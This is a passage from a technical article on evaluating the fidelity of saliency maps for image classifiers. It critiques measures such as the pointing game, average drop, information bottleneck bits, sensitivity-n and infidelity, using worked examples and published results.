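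Selvaraju and colleagues changed the game's rules to cover the network's five most probable classes, including classes that aren't in the image. A method also scores a hit if its map for an absent class stays below a threshold. Grad-CAM scored 70.58% and c-MWP 60.30%. This version rewards a method for showing little evidence when the network is wrong, although an accurate map should show whatever led the network to the mistake. Elsewhere in the paper, Selvaraju and colleagues use maps for wrong predictions in this way, to show that "seemingly unreasonable predictions have reasonable explanations". A weak map may be right if the network gives the absent class a low score, but the rules don't take that score into account.

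A similar ambiguity affects their test with adversarial noise, a tiny change to an image that misleads the network. The noise lowered the probability of "boxer" from 0.40 to almost zero and raised that of "airliner" above 0.9999. Grad-CAM still located the dog, which they took as a sign of robustness. The map may be accurate, because it explains the logit for "boxer" and not the final probability. Or it may fail to reflect a large change in the network's behaviour.

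### Is there a trade-off between fidelity and interpretability?

Selvaraju and colleagues believe that a more faithful visualization is typically less interpretable, and vice versa. They argue that a fully faithful explanation would be a complete description of the model, which nobody could read.

This seems to confuse accuracy with completeness. A short statement can be perfectly accurate, such as "The score fell by 0.4 when a grey square covered the dog's face". An accurate heatmap has as many values as an inaccurate one for the same image, and it need not be harder to read. Their results don't show a trade-off either, since Guided Grad-CAM did better than guided backpropagation in both human studies and in the correlation with occlusion.

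Leaving something out to make a map clearer is a more limited trade-off. The ReLU step removes evidence against the class, so the map no longer distinguishes regions that lower the score from regions that have no effect. This misleads only viewers who don't know about the omission.

### Grad-CAM++ keeps only what the map marks

In *Grad-CAM++*, Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) aimed to produce maps that cover whole objects and every object of a class. They replaced Grad-CAM's plain average with a weighted sum of the positive derivatives, so that patterns occupying few cells remain visible on the map. They criticised earlier evaluations for relying on human judgement or on the location of objects, which "need not correlate with the actual factors responsible for the network's decision".

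Their measures of faithfulness keep the marked regions instead of removing them. They scale the saliency map, multiply the image by it so that unmarked regions turn dark, and run the network again. If the score is Y for the full image and O for the darkened one, the drop is max(0, Y − O)/Y. A fall from 0.8 to 0.4 is a drop of 50%. They average the drop over all images and count how often the score rises. A third measure is the percentage of images on which Grad-CAM++ has the smaller drop.

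On ImageNet, the average drop was 36.84% for Grad-CAM++ and 46.56% for Grad-CAM, and the score rose for 17.05% of images with Grad-CAM++ and 13.42% with Grad-CAM. On PASCAL VOC 2007, Grad-CAM++ again had the smaller drop, but the score rose for more images with Grad-CAM (21.43% against 18.96%).

These measures have a serious flaw, because a fake method can do better on them than real ones. Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, built a fake method whose map is 1 everywhere except for a zero in the top-left corner. It leaves the image almost unchanged, so the average drop on VGG-16 was 0.15%, compared with 32.88% for Grad-CAM++ and 66.42% for Grad-CAM. The score rose for 45.51% of images, more than for any real method, because even a tiny rise counts.

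The flaw also affects the comparison between the two real methods. Poppi and colleagues found that the average brightness of the maps on VGG-16 was about 26% of the maximum for Grad-CAM++ and 16% for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM++ therefore leaves more of the image visible, which by itself should reduce the drop. But it also did better when Poppi and colleagues removed or added pixels in order of their rank in the map, so its advantage probably isn't due only to brightness.

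Poppi and colleagues proposed a combined score that also rewards a map for marking little of the image and for staying the same when recomputed on the darkened image. Their fake map scores poorly on this measure. However, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) found in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* that a map with a value of 0.5 nearly everywhere gets a combined score comparable to real methods' scores. The preference for small maps also has the same problem as Samek and colleagues' file sizes, because a network may really use much of the image.

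To test trust, Chattopadhyay and colleagues asked 13 people with no knowledge of deep learning to compare Grad-CAM++ and Grad-CAM maps for 250 images. The images came from five classes that the network recognised especially well. Each image contributed one point, split according to the votes. Grad-CAM++ received 109.69 points and Grad-CAM 56.08, while 84.23 went to "same". Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM++ inspires greater trust in the model. But they had told people to choose the map that "best described the object in the image". An outline drawn by hand, without any network, could have won, so the vote measures plausibility.

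### Training a network to give plausible maps

If plausible maps were usually faithful, improving one property should improve the other. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested this with explanation-guided learning, which uses human annotations of the relevant region during training. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and added a shortcut, either a coloured patch in the corner, a typical background or a tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the type of clothing in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images.

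Some versions of the training penalised saliency outside the clothing or rewarded saliency maps that matched its outline. These versions increased the share of the map inside the outline by up to 14 percentage points on average, but improved accuracy by at most 1.6 points on average when the shortcut no longer matched the clothing. Training on images that showed only the clothing improved this accuracy by up to 4.8 points. The gains in plausibility were also largest for gradient-based maps, the kind used in training, and smaller for occlusion maps. This suggests that the training changed the gradients more than it changed what the network relied on.

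Dembinsky and colleagues measured fidelity by removing pixels, both most relevant first and least relevant first, and checking how long the network kept its original prediction, with early steps counting more. Fidelity improved less reliably than plausibility and sometimes fell. In one case, where the shortcut was a coloured patch, a combination of training methods made the network more accurate without the patch and more reliant on the clothing. The maps became more plausible, but fidelity fell for all the saliency methods. They attribute this to the maps having moved further towards the clothing than the network's behaviour had.

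The measure may be another cause because, like the AOPC, it depends on the network as well as the map. An accurate map gets a high score when the network relies on a small patch and loses its prediction as soon as that patch is removed, whereas an equally accurate map would score lower for a network that relies on a whole garment, since that network may keep its prediction for longer. Dembinsky and colleagues describe the measure as a test of sensitivity "under a specified perturbation process".

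## Karl Schulz and colleagues measure information in bits

The values in a Grad-CAM heatmap have no unit, and a low value doesn't show that the network can do without a region. Schulz and colleagues wanted a saliency method whose low values would guarantee that. In the locomotive photograph, a dark area over the engine should mean that the network doesn't need the engine. Their method, information bottleneck attribution, adds noise inside the network and measures in bits how much information must get past the noise for the network to recognise the class. They present it as a way of making maps, not as a fidelity measure, but if the guarantee holds, the low-value areas of every map are correct by construction.

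### Adding noise inside the network

In information theory, one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The mutual information of two quantities is the average amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero if they are independent, so pure noise shares no information with the signal it replaces.

Schulz and colleagues choose one layer in the middle of a trained network and estimate the usual mean and variance of each of its activations. For a given photograph, they then mix the activations R with noise:

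Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε,

where ε is random noise from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance. The later layers receive Z instead of R, and the network's weights stay as they are. Each activation has its own λ between 0 and 1. If λ is 1, the activation passes unchanged, and if λ is 0, only noise passes.

This is still a kind of removal, with noise as the replacement value, but in a layer rather than in the image. Matching the noise to the usual mean and variance should disturb the later layers less than a grey square would. Schulz and colleagues concede that the match is imperfect, because Z doesn't in general have the same mean and variance as R.

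### Charging for the information that gets through

The method charges for whatever gets past the noise. The charge is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero only if they are identical. Here it compares the distribution of Z for this photograph with the distribution of pure noise. Both are normal, so the charge for one activation follows from a standard formula, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, spell out in an appendix:

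charge = −ln(1 − λ) + ½((1 − λ)² + λ²z²) − ½,

where z is the number of standard deviations between the activation and its mean. Dividing by ln 2 converts the charge to bits. It is zero when λ is 0. When λ is 0.5, an activation at its mean costs 0.46 bits, and one that is two standard deviations away costs 1.18 bits. As λ approaches 1, the charge grows without limit.

Making a heatmap takes four steps:

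1. Set every λ to about 0.993, so that the network works almost as before.
2. Compute the loss, L = L_CE + βL_I. The classification loss L_CE is low when the network gives the correct class a high probability. L_I is the total charge, and β sets how much it counts.
3. Adjust every λ to lower the loss. Do this ten times, each time with ten different samples of noise.
4. At each position in the layer, add up the charges for all feature maps, and enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the image.

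In a photograph of monkeys, the faces received up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree received close to zero.

These bits measure information about the layer's activations, not about the class. Picking one of 1,000 equally likely classes takes about 10 bits, while four pixels with 3 bits each total 12. A high value means that the activations at that position are passed on precisely, but it doesn't measure how much they raise the score.

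Schulz and colleagues also trained a second network to predict the λ values, so that new heatmaps can be computed quickly. This version did worse in most of their tests, and they recommend fitting the noise to each image separately.

### What zero bits guarantees

Computing the mutual information of R and Z exactly would require the true distribution of Z over all images, P(Z), which is intractable. Schulz and colleagues replace it with a simpler distribution, Q(Z), in which every activation is normal and independent of the others. The exact relation is

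I[R, Z] = L_I − KL(P(Z) ‖ Q(Z)),

where L_I is here the average charge over all images. A KL divergence is never negative, so L_I is an upper bound on the mutual information. If the charge for a region is zero, no information from it gets through. If the network still predicts the class, that information "is not necessary for the network's prediction".

The argument holds even though it assumes that activations are independent, which Schulz and colleagues admit is generally false. The false assumption only makes the average estimate of information too high. The estimate for a single photograph is one term of that average and could be too high or too low, but by the formula above it is zero only if λ is zero.

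However, a score of zero bits shows only that the network can manage without a region, not that it ignores the region. Schulz and colleagues concede that information from such a region "might still be used when no noise is added". Suppose the network can recognise the locomotive from either headlamp alone. The bottleneck can reduce the number of bits by letting only one headlamp through, and the other then scores zero, although the unmodified network may use both. Schulz and colleagues criticised existing methods because they can't guarantee that the network ignores a low-scored locomotive, but their own method can't guarantee this either.

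Schulz and colleagues also acknowledge that maps can vary slightly from run to run, and that their method may discard some evidence when an image contains several objects of the same class. Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, tested how saliency methods handle such redundancy. They used a trained network to generate two patches on a background of noise, so that either one alone gave the same output as both. A fair map should give the patches similar importance. For the information bottleneck, the correlation between the two patches' importance was −0.223, so when one received more, the other tended to receive less. For Grad-CAM, the correlation was 0.243.

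A high value guarantees nothing. In another experiment, Khakzar and colleagues generated 1,000 images with a patch that had no effect on the output. They measured how much importance each method wrongly assigned to this patch, with 0 being ideal. The information bottleneck scored 0.211, Grad-CAM 0.135, and a plain gradient map 0.835.

Two further gaps separate the proof from an actual heatmap. First, the proof covers only regions with exactly zero bits, while the paper's abstract extends the guarantee to regions scored "close to zero". Schulz and colleagues compute λ with a function that approaches zero but never reaches it, so apart from rounding, no region scores exactly zero. Small amounts can matter because a hundred pixels with a tenth of a bit each add up to 10 bits, enough in principle to identify one class in a thousand. Someone has to decide how close to zero is close enough, because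 the proof doesn't specify it.

The other gap is that the proof covers positions in a layer, not pixels. Each position in a middle layer responds to a patch of the image larger than the spot it covers on the map, so information about the engine's wheels may pass through a position above the rails. Zhang and colleagues call enlarging the map to image size a further approximation for this kind of reason. A dark engine on the map therefore doesn't strictly guarantee that the engine's pixels are unnecessary.

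### Blocking information can correct the network

The noise also affects which class the network predicts. ResNet-50, one of two networks in the study, normally classified 76.0% of the test images correctly. With the bottleneck, at the β that Schulz and colleagues preferred, it classified 98.4% correctly. The method adjusts λ to raise the probability of the correct class, so it can block evidence against that class.

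This means that for more than a fifth of the images, the network's answer was wrong but became right when the bottleneck blocked some information. The blocked information was unnecessary for the correct answer, but it had probably helped cause the wrong one. A developer looking for the cause of an error would want the map to highlight that information. *AttributionLab* (2023), which tests saliency methods on networks with a known answer, rates this method as the most faithful, relative to the others, at finding features that support a class, but notes that the method can't show features that count against one.

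Blocking too much has the opposite effect. When β was ten times higher, only 42.7% of the images remained correctly classified, so some regions with low values must have contained evidence needed for the classification. The guarantee applies only where the prediction stays the same after the noise is added.

### Settings that change the number of bits

Schulz and colleagues call bits an "absolute frame of reference" for comparing models, inputs and regions. Sixt (2024), one of the four researchers, repeats the phrase in a dissertation. Bits have a definite meaning and a natural zero, unlike the values in a Grad-CAM map, but the number of bits depends on β.

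When Schulz and colleagues raised β from 1/k to 10/k, where k is the number of activations in the layer, the average measured information per activation in ResNet-50 fell from 0.248 to 0.098. The network with the bottleneck still classified nearly all images correctly, and the maps did about equally well in the removal test described below. So the same network seems to need 2.5 times as much information when β is 1/k as when it is 10/k. The network doesn't determine which β is right, and comparisons in bits are meaningful only between measurements that use the same β. *TIB* (2026), a bottleneck method for models that combine different kinds of data, instead lets the balance between prediction and compression vary by input.

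The choice of layer is also a compromise. A late layer's coarse grid makes the map blurry. An early layer has a finer grid, but Zhang and colleagues argue that the assumption of normal, independent activations is worse there and makes the method overestimate the information passing through, so it blocks too much. In their photograph of a broom, the broom gradually disappeared from the map as they moved the bottleneck towards the image. They also fault the method for highlighting a rubbish bin next to the broom, which is less convincing because a network may well use a bin as evidence for a broom. Khakzar and colleagues have stronger evidence for choosing a late layer. The score for importance wrongly assigned to their irrelevant patch rose from 0.211 in the last block of a ResNet to 0.315 in the first.

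Schulz and colleagues also blur the λ values. Without blurring, the maps show a grid pattern because the network's later layers skip some positions. The researchers regard this pattern as overfitting, and blurring does make the maps more stable. But if the later layers skip those positions, a map that gives them zero bits is correct, and blurring makes it less accurate in that respect.

### Removing tiles from both ends of the ranking

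Schulz and colleagues compared their method with others in three tests. One, sensitivity-n, checks whether the total importance of randomly masked pixels correlates with the fall in the score. When they masked single pixels, all methods had correlations below about 0.1, and the test barely distinguished them. With tiles of 8 by 8 pixels, the correlations rose to about 0.3, and the information bottleneck did best on both networks once the masks covered more than 2,000 pixels. An occlusion map made with tiles of the same size did perfectly for small masks, because its values are the changes in score that the test measures.

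For the second test, they extended the removal test of Samek and colleagues. They point out that removing the most relevant tiles first rewards a map for finding tiles that disrupt the network quickly, even if those tiles contain no meaningful information. So they also removed tiles in the opposite order, least relevant first, which rewards a map for finding regions that are enough to preserve the prediction. They rescaled the probability p of the class as

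s = (p − b)/(t − b),

where t is the average top probability on the original images and b is the average output when every tile is gone. The final score is the area between the two curves. Suppose the average of s over all steps is 0.2 when the most relevant tiles go first and 0.7 when they go last. The area is then 0.5. A random ranking scores about zero, because both orders do equal damage on average.

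The subtraction also helps when a replacement value disturbs the network regardless of what it covers. This lowers both curves, so some of the effect cancels out. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) studied a measure of the same kind in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*. When they filled the gaps with pieces of training images, integrated gradients ranked first of three methods if the most relevant parts were removed first, and last if the least relevant parts were removed first. With fills from an image-generating model, these two rankings were reversed. Their combined measure ranked methods consistently across 40 ways of removing parts of an image. This consistency is a good reason to prefer the area to either curve alone, although it doesn't show that the measure is right.

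The table shows the results for 8-by-8-pixel tiles and for the third test, which measures how much of the map's top-ranked area lies inside a box around the object.

| Method | Area, ResNet-50 | Area, VGG-16 | Share in box, ResNet-50 | Share in box, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information bottleneck | 0.572 | 0.582 | 0.620 | 0.593 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.565 | 0.555 | 0.468 | 0.419 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.536 | 0.510 | 0.465 | 0.399 |
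| Occlusion, 14 by 14 patches | 0.228 | 0.402 | 0.341 | 0.358 |
| Random | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

The information bottleneck had a slightly larger area than Guided Grad-CAM on both networks. With tiles of 14 by 14 pixels, however, Guided Grad-CAM was slightly ahead on ResNet-50.

The comparison was also uneven. Schulz and colleagues chose the settings of their own method, including β and the amount of blurring, by searching for the best result on this same removal test. For the other methods, they used the settings that the inventors had suggested. With β = 100/k, their method would have scored 0.534 on ResNet-50, just below Grad-CAM, so the choice of β alone could have decided the outcome. The test also suits their method because the bottleneck searches for a region that is enough to preserve the class, and removing the least relevant tiles first favors methods that find such a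 region.

Selvaraju and colleagues judged whether Grad-CAM was faithful by comparing its maps with occlusion maps, but in this test Grad-CAM did more than twice as well as occlusion on ResNet-50. This result suggests that many of the differences they counted as errors in Grad-CAM are improvements. Occlusion scored only 0.162 with patches of 8 by 8 pixels, so larger patches might narrow the gap.

### Boxes bring back human judgement

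For the box test, Schulz and colleagues used 11,849 ImageNet photographs in which a human-drawn box around the object covered less than a third of the picture. For a box of n pixels, they took the n highest-scoring pixels in the heatmap and measured the share that lay inside the box. Their method led by 0.152 on both networks, a much larger margin than in the removal test, and they hadn't tuned it for the box test.

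But the result is better evidence about location than about fidelity. Like the pointing game, the box test can penalise an accurate map, because it assumes that a model uses the same features as humans, which Khakzar and colleagues call "a crude assumption". The test can still be useful when there is independent evidence that the network relies on the object itself.

The formula matters as well as the boxes. Schulz and colleagues considered measuring the share of a map's total importance that falls inside the box. With that formula, the plain gradient map came first on ResNet-50, because a few pixels with extreme values dominated the total. They sensibly rejected the formula for this reason, but their decision rested on a judgment about how to treat extreme values rather than on evidence about the network.

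Zhang and colleagues object to the formula that Schulz and colleagues kept, because it uses only the ranking of the pixels and doesn't account for how much importance lies outside the box. Their alternative applies a series of thresholds to the map and, at each one, divides the importance inside the box by the number of pixels above the threshold. On VGG-16, guided backpropagation scored higher than the information bottleneck with this measure (0.421 to 0.356), but lower in the original test (0.373 to 0.593). Zhang and colleagues themselves say that guided backpropagation reconstructs image features instead of explaining the prediction. They describe their alternative more cautiously, as a measure of "visual/human interpretability".

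### Moving the bottleneck to the pixels

To avoid enlarging a coarse grid, Zhang and colleagues first find which activations in a deep layer pass the original bottleneck, then search for a mask on the image that produces similar activations. This mask gives a better estimate of the distribution of Z than the simple normal one, and they use that estimate to fit a second bottleneck directly to the pixels. Their method did better than the original in several tests, but they advise using both with caution.

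Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Attribution*, also add the noise to the pixels. They criticise the 2020 method for assuming that features are normally distributed, which isn't true of pixels. That is a good reason not to apply the original formula to an image, but Schulz and colleagues applied it to a middle layer, where they thought the assumption was reasonable.

Chen and colleagues train a second network to set a noise level for every pixel value. Its loss combines the classification loss with β times the average logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio. To convert the noise levels into information, they use a result from information theory:

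dI/dγ = ½ mmse(γ),

where γ is the signal-to-noise ratio and mmse is the smallest average squared error that any procedure could achieve when reconstructing the original from the noisy version. If a pixel is hard to reconstruct, making it slightly clearer provides a lot of information. Chen and colleagues estimate this error by training a denoiser, the kind of network that diffusion models use to generate images, and add up the results over a range of noise levels. The calculation no longer needs normally distributed pixels. It does need the best possible denoiser, and a trained one will generally make larger errors than the best, so it should overestimate the information.

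To compare methods, they start with an image of pure noise and restore the original pixel values in order of their heatmap scores until the network is 90% confident. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, their method needed 2.5% of the values, compared with 13.2% for the method of Zhang and colleagues and 16.5% for the original bottleneck. They take this to mean that their maps identify the most critical information.

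But a smaller share doesn't necessarily mean higher fidelity. Their method searches for a small amount of information that preserves the class in noise, and finding it improves the method's score on the test. The network may use much more information on the intact photograph. The method also sets the noise separately for each colour value of each pixel, so it may find a sparse pattern that triggers the class but has little to do with how the network recognises the photograph.

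Chen and colleagues also used human-drawn boxes, but counted only the pixel values needed for 90% confidence. All three bottleneck methods scored between 0.997 and 0.998, so the test couldn't separate them. When they switched to masks that follow the object's outline, the scores were 0.511 for their method, 0.488 for the original bottleneck and 0.468 for that of Zhang and colleagues. They argue that outlines show more accurately whether a map concentrates on features "relevant to the model's decision-making". But a more precise outline only makes the test stricter about location and adds no information about what the network uses.

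## Definitions by how well the map predicts changes in the score

Suppose a map of the locomotive photograph gives the engine a value of 0.4, the rails 0.39 and the sky 0, but removing each region on its own lowers the score by 0.4, 0.01 and 0. The map has the right order but greatly overstates the importance of the rails. The AOPC can't detect this error because it depends only on the order. Another family of fidelity measures can, because it tests the map's values as predictions of how much the score will change. *DeepFaith* (2025), which proposes a common framework for fidelity measures, also distinguishes measures that check a map's values from those that check only their relative order.

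You can't always tell from a measure's name which kind it is. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) defines "prediction gap fidelity" by adding noise to every feature outside the map's top k and recording how far the prediction moves. The result depends on k, the amount of noise and which features are in the top k, but not on the values the map gives them.

### LIME fits a simple model around one photograph

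Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, require an explanation to have "local fidelity", which means that it must correspond to how the model behaves near the input in question. Their method, LIME, divides a photograph into superpixels (connected patches of similar pixels) and makes many copies with random superpixels greyed out. It then fits a weighted sum to the classifier's scores for these copies:

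g(z′) = w₁z′₁ + w₂z′₂ + …,

where z′ᵢ is 1 if superpixel i is visible and 0 if it is grey. The weights are the saliency map. LIME chooses them to make the following error small:

L = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²).

The sum runs over the altered copies z, f(z) is the classifier's score for z, and D(x, z) is the distance from z to the original photograph x. The factor π(z) gives more weight to copies closer to x.

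The width σ determines what counts as nearby. A copy at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one at twice that distance has 0.02. If σ is large, a mostly grey picture counts almost as much as a nearly intact one. Evaluators choose σ and the distance measure, so two of them can disagree about a map's local fidelity without either making a mistake.

LIME also limits how many superpixels can have a nonzero weight, to keep the explanation readable. This limit does create the trade-off between fidelity and interpretability that Selvaraju and colleagues believed in, because a sum restricted to ten superpixels can't fit better than an unrestricted one.

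Ribeiro and colleagues admit that no such map can explain some of a model's behaviour. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", the presence or absence of superpixels can't explain why. And if the model is highly non-linear even near the photograph, there may be no weighted sum that fits. They suggest estimating how well the sum fits and telling the user. This is a good idea because it would warn the user about a poor fit. But a good fit shows only that the map predicts the scores of partly grey copies.

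### Removing one feature at a time

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, ask whether a map's values indicate "true" importance. Since the true values are rarely available, they remove features, measure the drop in the probability of the predicted class, and correlate the drops with the map's values. If φᵢ is the map's value for feature i, and f(x∖i) is the score without that feature, then

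faithfulness = correlation between φᵢ and f(x) − f(x∖i), taken over the features i.

For the engine, rails and sky, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation is only 0.54, even though the order is perfect. Doubling every value, or adding 1 to every value, leaves the correlation unchanged, so it depends on the relative gaps between values and not on their size.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola point out that removing a feature isn't always meaningful in an image network, because something has to take its place. They consider removal more reliable in their own "self-explaining" networks, which in the simplest case compute the score as the sum of θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x), where hᵢ is a feature or learned concept and θᵢ is its coefficient. They remove a feature by setting its coefficient to zero, so they need no replacement value.

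This solves one problem but narrows the meaning of removal. The network computes all the coefficients from the full input, so the other coefficients may still depend on the removed feature. Removing the feature also lowers the sum by exactly θᵢhᵢ, so the test partly confirms how the network is built.

Removing single features also misses evidence that occurs twice, just as an occlusion map does. Ribeiro and colleagues saw a similar problem when explaining decision trees that classified product reviews. A greedy procedure that removed words one by one often failed to find the words the trees used, because changing a single word often had no effect.

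### Removing random sets of features

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, extend the test to sets of features. A map satisfies their property, sensitivity-n, if for every set S of n features

Σ φᵢ = f(x) − f(x∖S),

where the sum runs over the features in S, and f(x∖S) is the score after setting those features to zero. An occlusion map made by setting one feature at a time to zero satisfies this for n = 1 by construction. Integrated gradients satisfies it when S contains all the features. That method averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the photograph, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two.

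There are too many sets to test them all, so Ancona and colleagues draw 100 random sets for each n and report the Pearson correlation between the two sides of the equation. This is a weaker requirement than the equation itself, because a map whose values are all double what the equation requires still has a correlation of 1.

In their experiments, the correlation for single-feature occlusion always fell as n grew. They recommend integrated gradients and similar methods for capturing the joint effects of many features. On a handwritten 0, for example, integrated gradients highlighted the blank centre and occlusion didn't. When they removed pixels in the order each map ranked them, the score changed faster at first with the occlusion map, but after about 20 pixels it changed more with integrated gradients. They conclude that the two methods have different goals, and reporting results for many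 values of n makes this visible.

*Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) instead fixes the size of the sets in advance and allows replacement values other than zero. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025), which uses the evaluation toolkit Quantus, attributes the name "faithfulness correlation" to this version. A reader who sees the name therefore has to check whether the evaluator removed single features or random sets.

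Random sets have an advantage over removal curves because the map does not influence which images the evaluator tests. A removal curve, as Schulz and colleagues pointed out, can favor a map that selects squares whose removal happens to disrupt the network. With random sets, the map must predict small changes in the score as well as large ones, and rises as well as falls, so its negative values count. However, if black pixels disturb the network, a map can do well only by predicting that disturbance too.

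### The assumption that effects add up

These measures compare a sum of map values with the effect of removing several features together, so they assume that the effects of features add up. The assumption fails when, as before, either of the locomotive's headlamps is enough to add 0.7 to the score. No map can then satisfy both sensitivity-1 and sensitivity-2. Removing either headlamp alone doesn't change the score, so sensitivity-1 requires each to have a value of 0. Removing both lowers the score by 0.7, so sensitivity-2 requires their values to add up to 0.7.

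Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods they compare satisfy sensitivity-n for every n only if the model is linear, or behaves linearly on the task, because one number per feature can't capture interactions. In one experiment, a very shallow network that judged the sentiment of film reviews was close to linear, with each word contributing almost independently of the others. All the methods gave equivalent results, and the correlations were as high as possible for nearly every n.

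For most deep networks, the correlation may be low because the map is poor or because the network combines features in a way that no list of separate values can express, and the correlation alone doesn't distinguish these causes.

### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, generalise sensitivity-n. They allow any random change to the input and use the squared error instead of a correlation:

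infidelity = E[(I · φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²].

I is the perturbation, a list of the amounts subtracted from each pixel. I · φ multiplies each amount by the map's value for that pixel and adds up the results, which gives the change the map predicts. The second term is the observed change in the score, and E is the average over random perturbations. A lower value is better, and zero means every prediction was right.

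This formula treats the map's values as rates of change, so it suits gradient maps better than the AOPC does. In the two-pixel model 2a + b, the gradient map (2, 1) has an infidelity of zero for every perturbation. Other maps, such as relevance maps, show contributions to the score. For these, Yeh and colleagues add up the values of the removed pixels, and they advise comparing the two kinds of map separately.

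In their experiments, they first multiply each map by the factor β that makes its infidelity as low as possible. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) builds this factor into the definition. If P is the predicted change I · φ and Δ is the observed change, then

β = E[PΔ]/E[P²], and the infidelity becomes E[Δ²] · (1 − c²),

where c = E[PΔ]/√(E[P²] · E[Δ²]) is a correlation computed without subtracting the averages. So the rescaled measure no longer tests the overall size of the map's values. It doesn't even test their overall sign. Since c is squared, reversing the sign of every value in the map leaves the infidelity unchanged.

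The factor E[Δ²] depends on the network and the perturbations but not on the map. If the perturbations change a network's score only slightly, even a poor map has low infidelity, so comparing infidelity between networks is risky. Yeh and colleagues report that the infidelity of gradient maps for handwritten digits was 2.42 on an ordinary network and 0.36 on one trained to resist misleading changes to its inputs. Some of this difference may arise because the second network's score changes less.

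### The best map depends on the perturbations

Yeh and colleagues also derive the map with the lowest possible infidelity. In a form equivalent to theirs, it is

φ* = (E[IIᵀ])⁻¹ · E[I(f(x) − f(x − I))],

provided that the inverse exists. IIᵀ is the table of products of every pair of entries in I. This is the standard least-squares solution for fitting a weighted sum to data, and the data are the changes in the score under the chosen perturbations. Different perturbations therefore generally lead to a different best map. In the headlamp example, counting a removed headlamp as 1 and a visible one as 0:

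| Perturbations | Best values for the headlamps | Lowest infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| One headlamp at a time | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Both together | Any two values that add up to 0.7 | 0 |
| Left, right or both, equally often | 0.23 and 0.23 | 0.054 |

The same network and photograph have three different answers, and in the last case even the best map makes errors.

Several well-known methods minimize infidelity for particular perturbations. The gradient map is optimal for tiny changes to single pixels, and the occlusion map is optimal for setting single pixels to zero. Shapley values, which average the effect of adding a feature to different sets of the others, are optimal for a certain distribution over random sets. Yeh and colleagues present this as a way of unifying the methods. But it also means that an evaluator can't use infidelity to decide whether a gradient map is better than an occlusion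 map, because the choice of perturbation already determines which one scores better.

For ImageNet photographs, they chose to remove squares between 10 and 30 pixels wide. The map they fitted to these perturbations had an infidelity of 0.04, compared with 0.15 for guided backpropagation, 0.24 for integrated gradients and 0.25 for a gradient-based map. They say the lower score is expected because they optimised their map for the measure.

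The fitted map is still useful as a benchmark because its error is roughly the lowest an additive map can reach for these squares. Most of the 0.24 error for integrated gradients could therefore be avoided with a different additive map. Comparing each map with the best possible one would make infidelity easier to interpret.

A good fit to one set of perturbations doesn't guarantee a good fit to another. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) proves that for any explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood of an input, there is another neighbourhood where its largest error is at least d, the smallest worst-case error that any simple model of the same kind could achieve over all inputs. In the proof, this second neighbourhood lies along the line towards an input where the explanation fails badly. It may consist of images nobody cares about, so the theorem doesn't make all neighbourhoods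 equally good choices, but evaluators do need a reason for the one they choose.

Yeh and colleagues pair infidelity with a measure they call sensitivity, which is unrelated to sensitivity-n. It is the largest change in the map when the input x moves by at most r:

max ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖, over all inputs y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r.

Low sensitivity does not guarantee fidelity. A method that gives every photograph the same map has a sensitivity of zero, the best possible score, but Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that such a map is useless. They also acknowledge that lowering sensitivity may harm fidelity if the model's output changes quickly with its input. When they averaged gradient maps over nearby inputs, more averaging kept lowering the sensitivity, but infidelity fell at first and then rose.

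### Whether infidelity is objective

Yeh and colleagues call both measures objective, in contrast to subjective ones such as surveys of how satisfied people are with an explanation. They are right that neither calculation uses anyone's opinion of the map. But their definition relies on "meaningful perturbations of interest", and someone has to decide which perturbations are meaningful.

They remove squares rather than scattered pixels, because removing scattered pixels destroys little information when their neighbours remain. The argument is sensible, but it doesn't determine how large the squares should be or what should replace them. *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test* (2024) also calls its measure infidelity, but multiplies every feature by its own random number between 0 and 1. This changes the whole input at once, halving each feature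 on average, whereas removing a square leaves most of a photograph intact.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that no method of this kind is free of assumptions and that researchers should report the ones they make along with the map. Reporting the perturbations would let others repeat the calculation but wouldn't show that the perturbations were the right ones. The choice of measure also matters, since Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity can reverse the rankings given by two common removal measures.

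Yeh and colleagues also appeal to human judgement. They praise their maps as cleaner and more focused on "the actual object being classified", which is evidence of plausibility. Their experiment with people is better because it had an approximately known answer. They combined pictures of birds and frogs with captions and trained one network to rely on the picture and another on the caption. Sixteen people saw maps from four methods and had to say which half of the image each network used.

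| Method | Infidelity | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 47% |
| Smoothed gradient | 0.38 | 50% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.35 | 53% |
| Map fitted to minimise infidelity | 0.00 | 88% |

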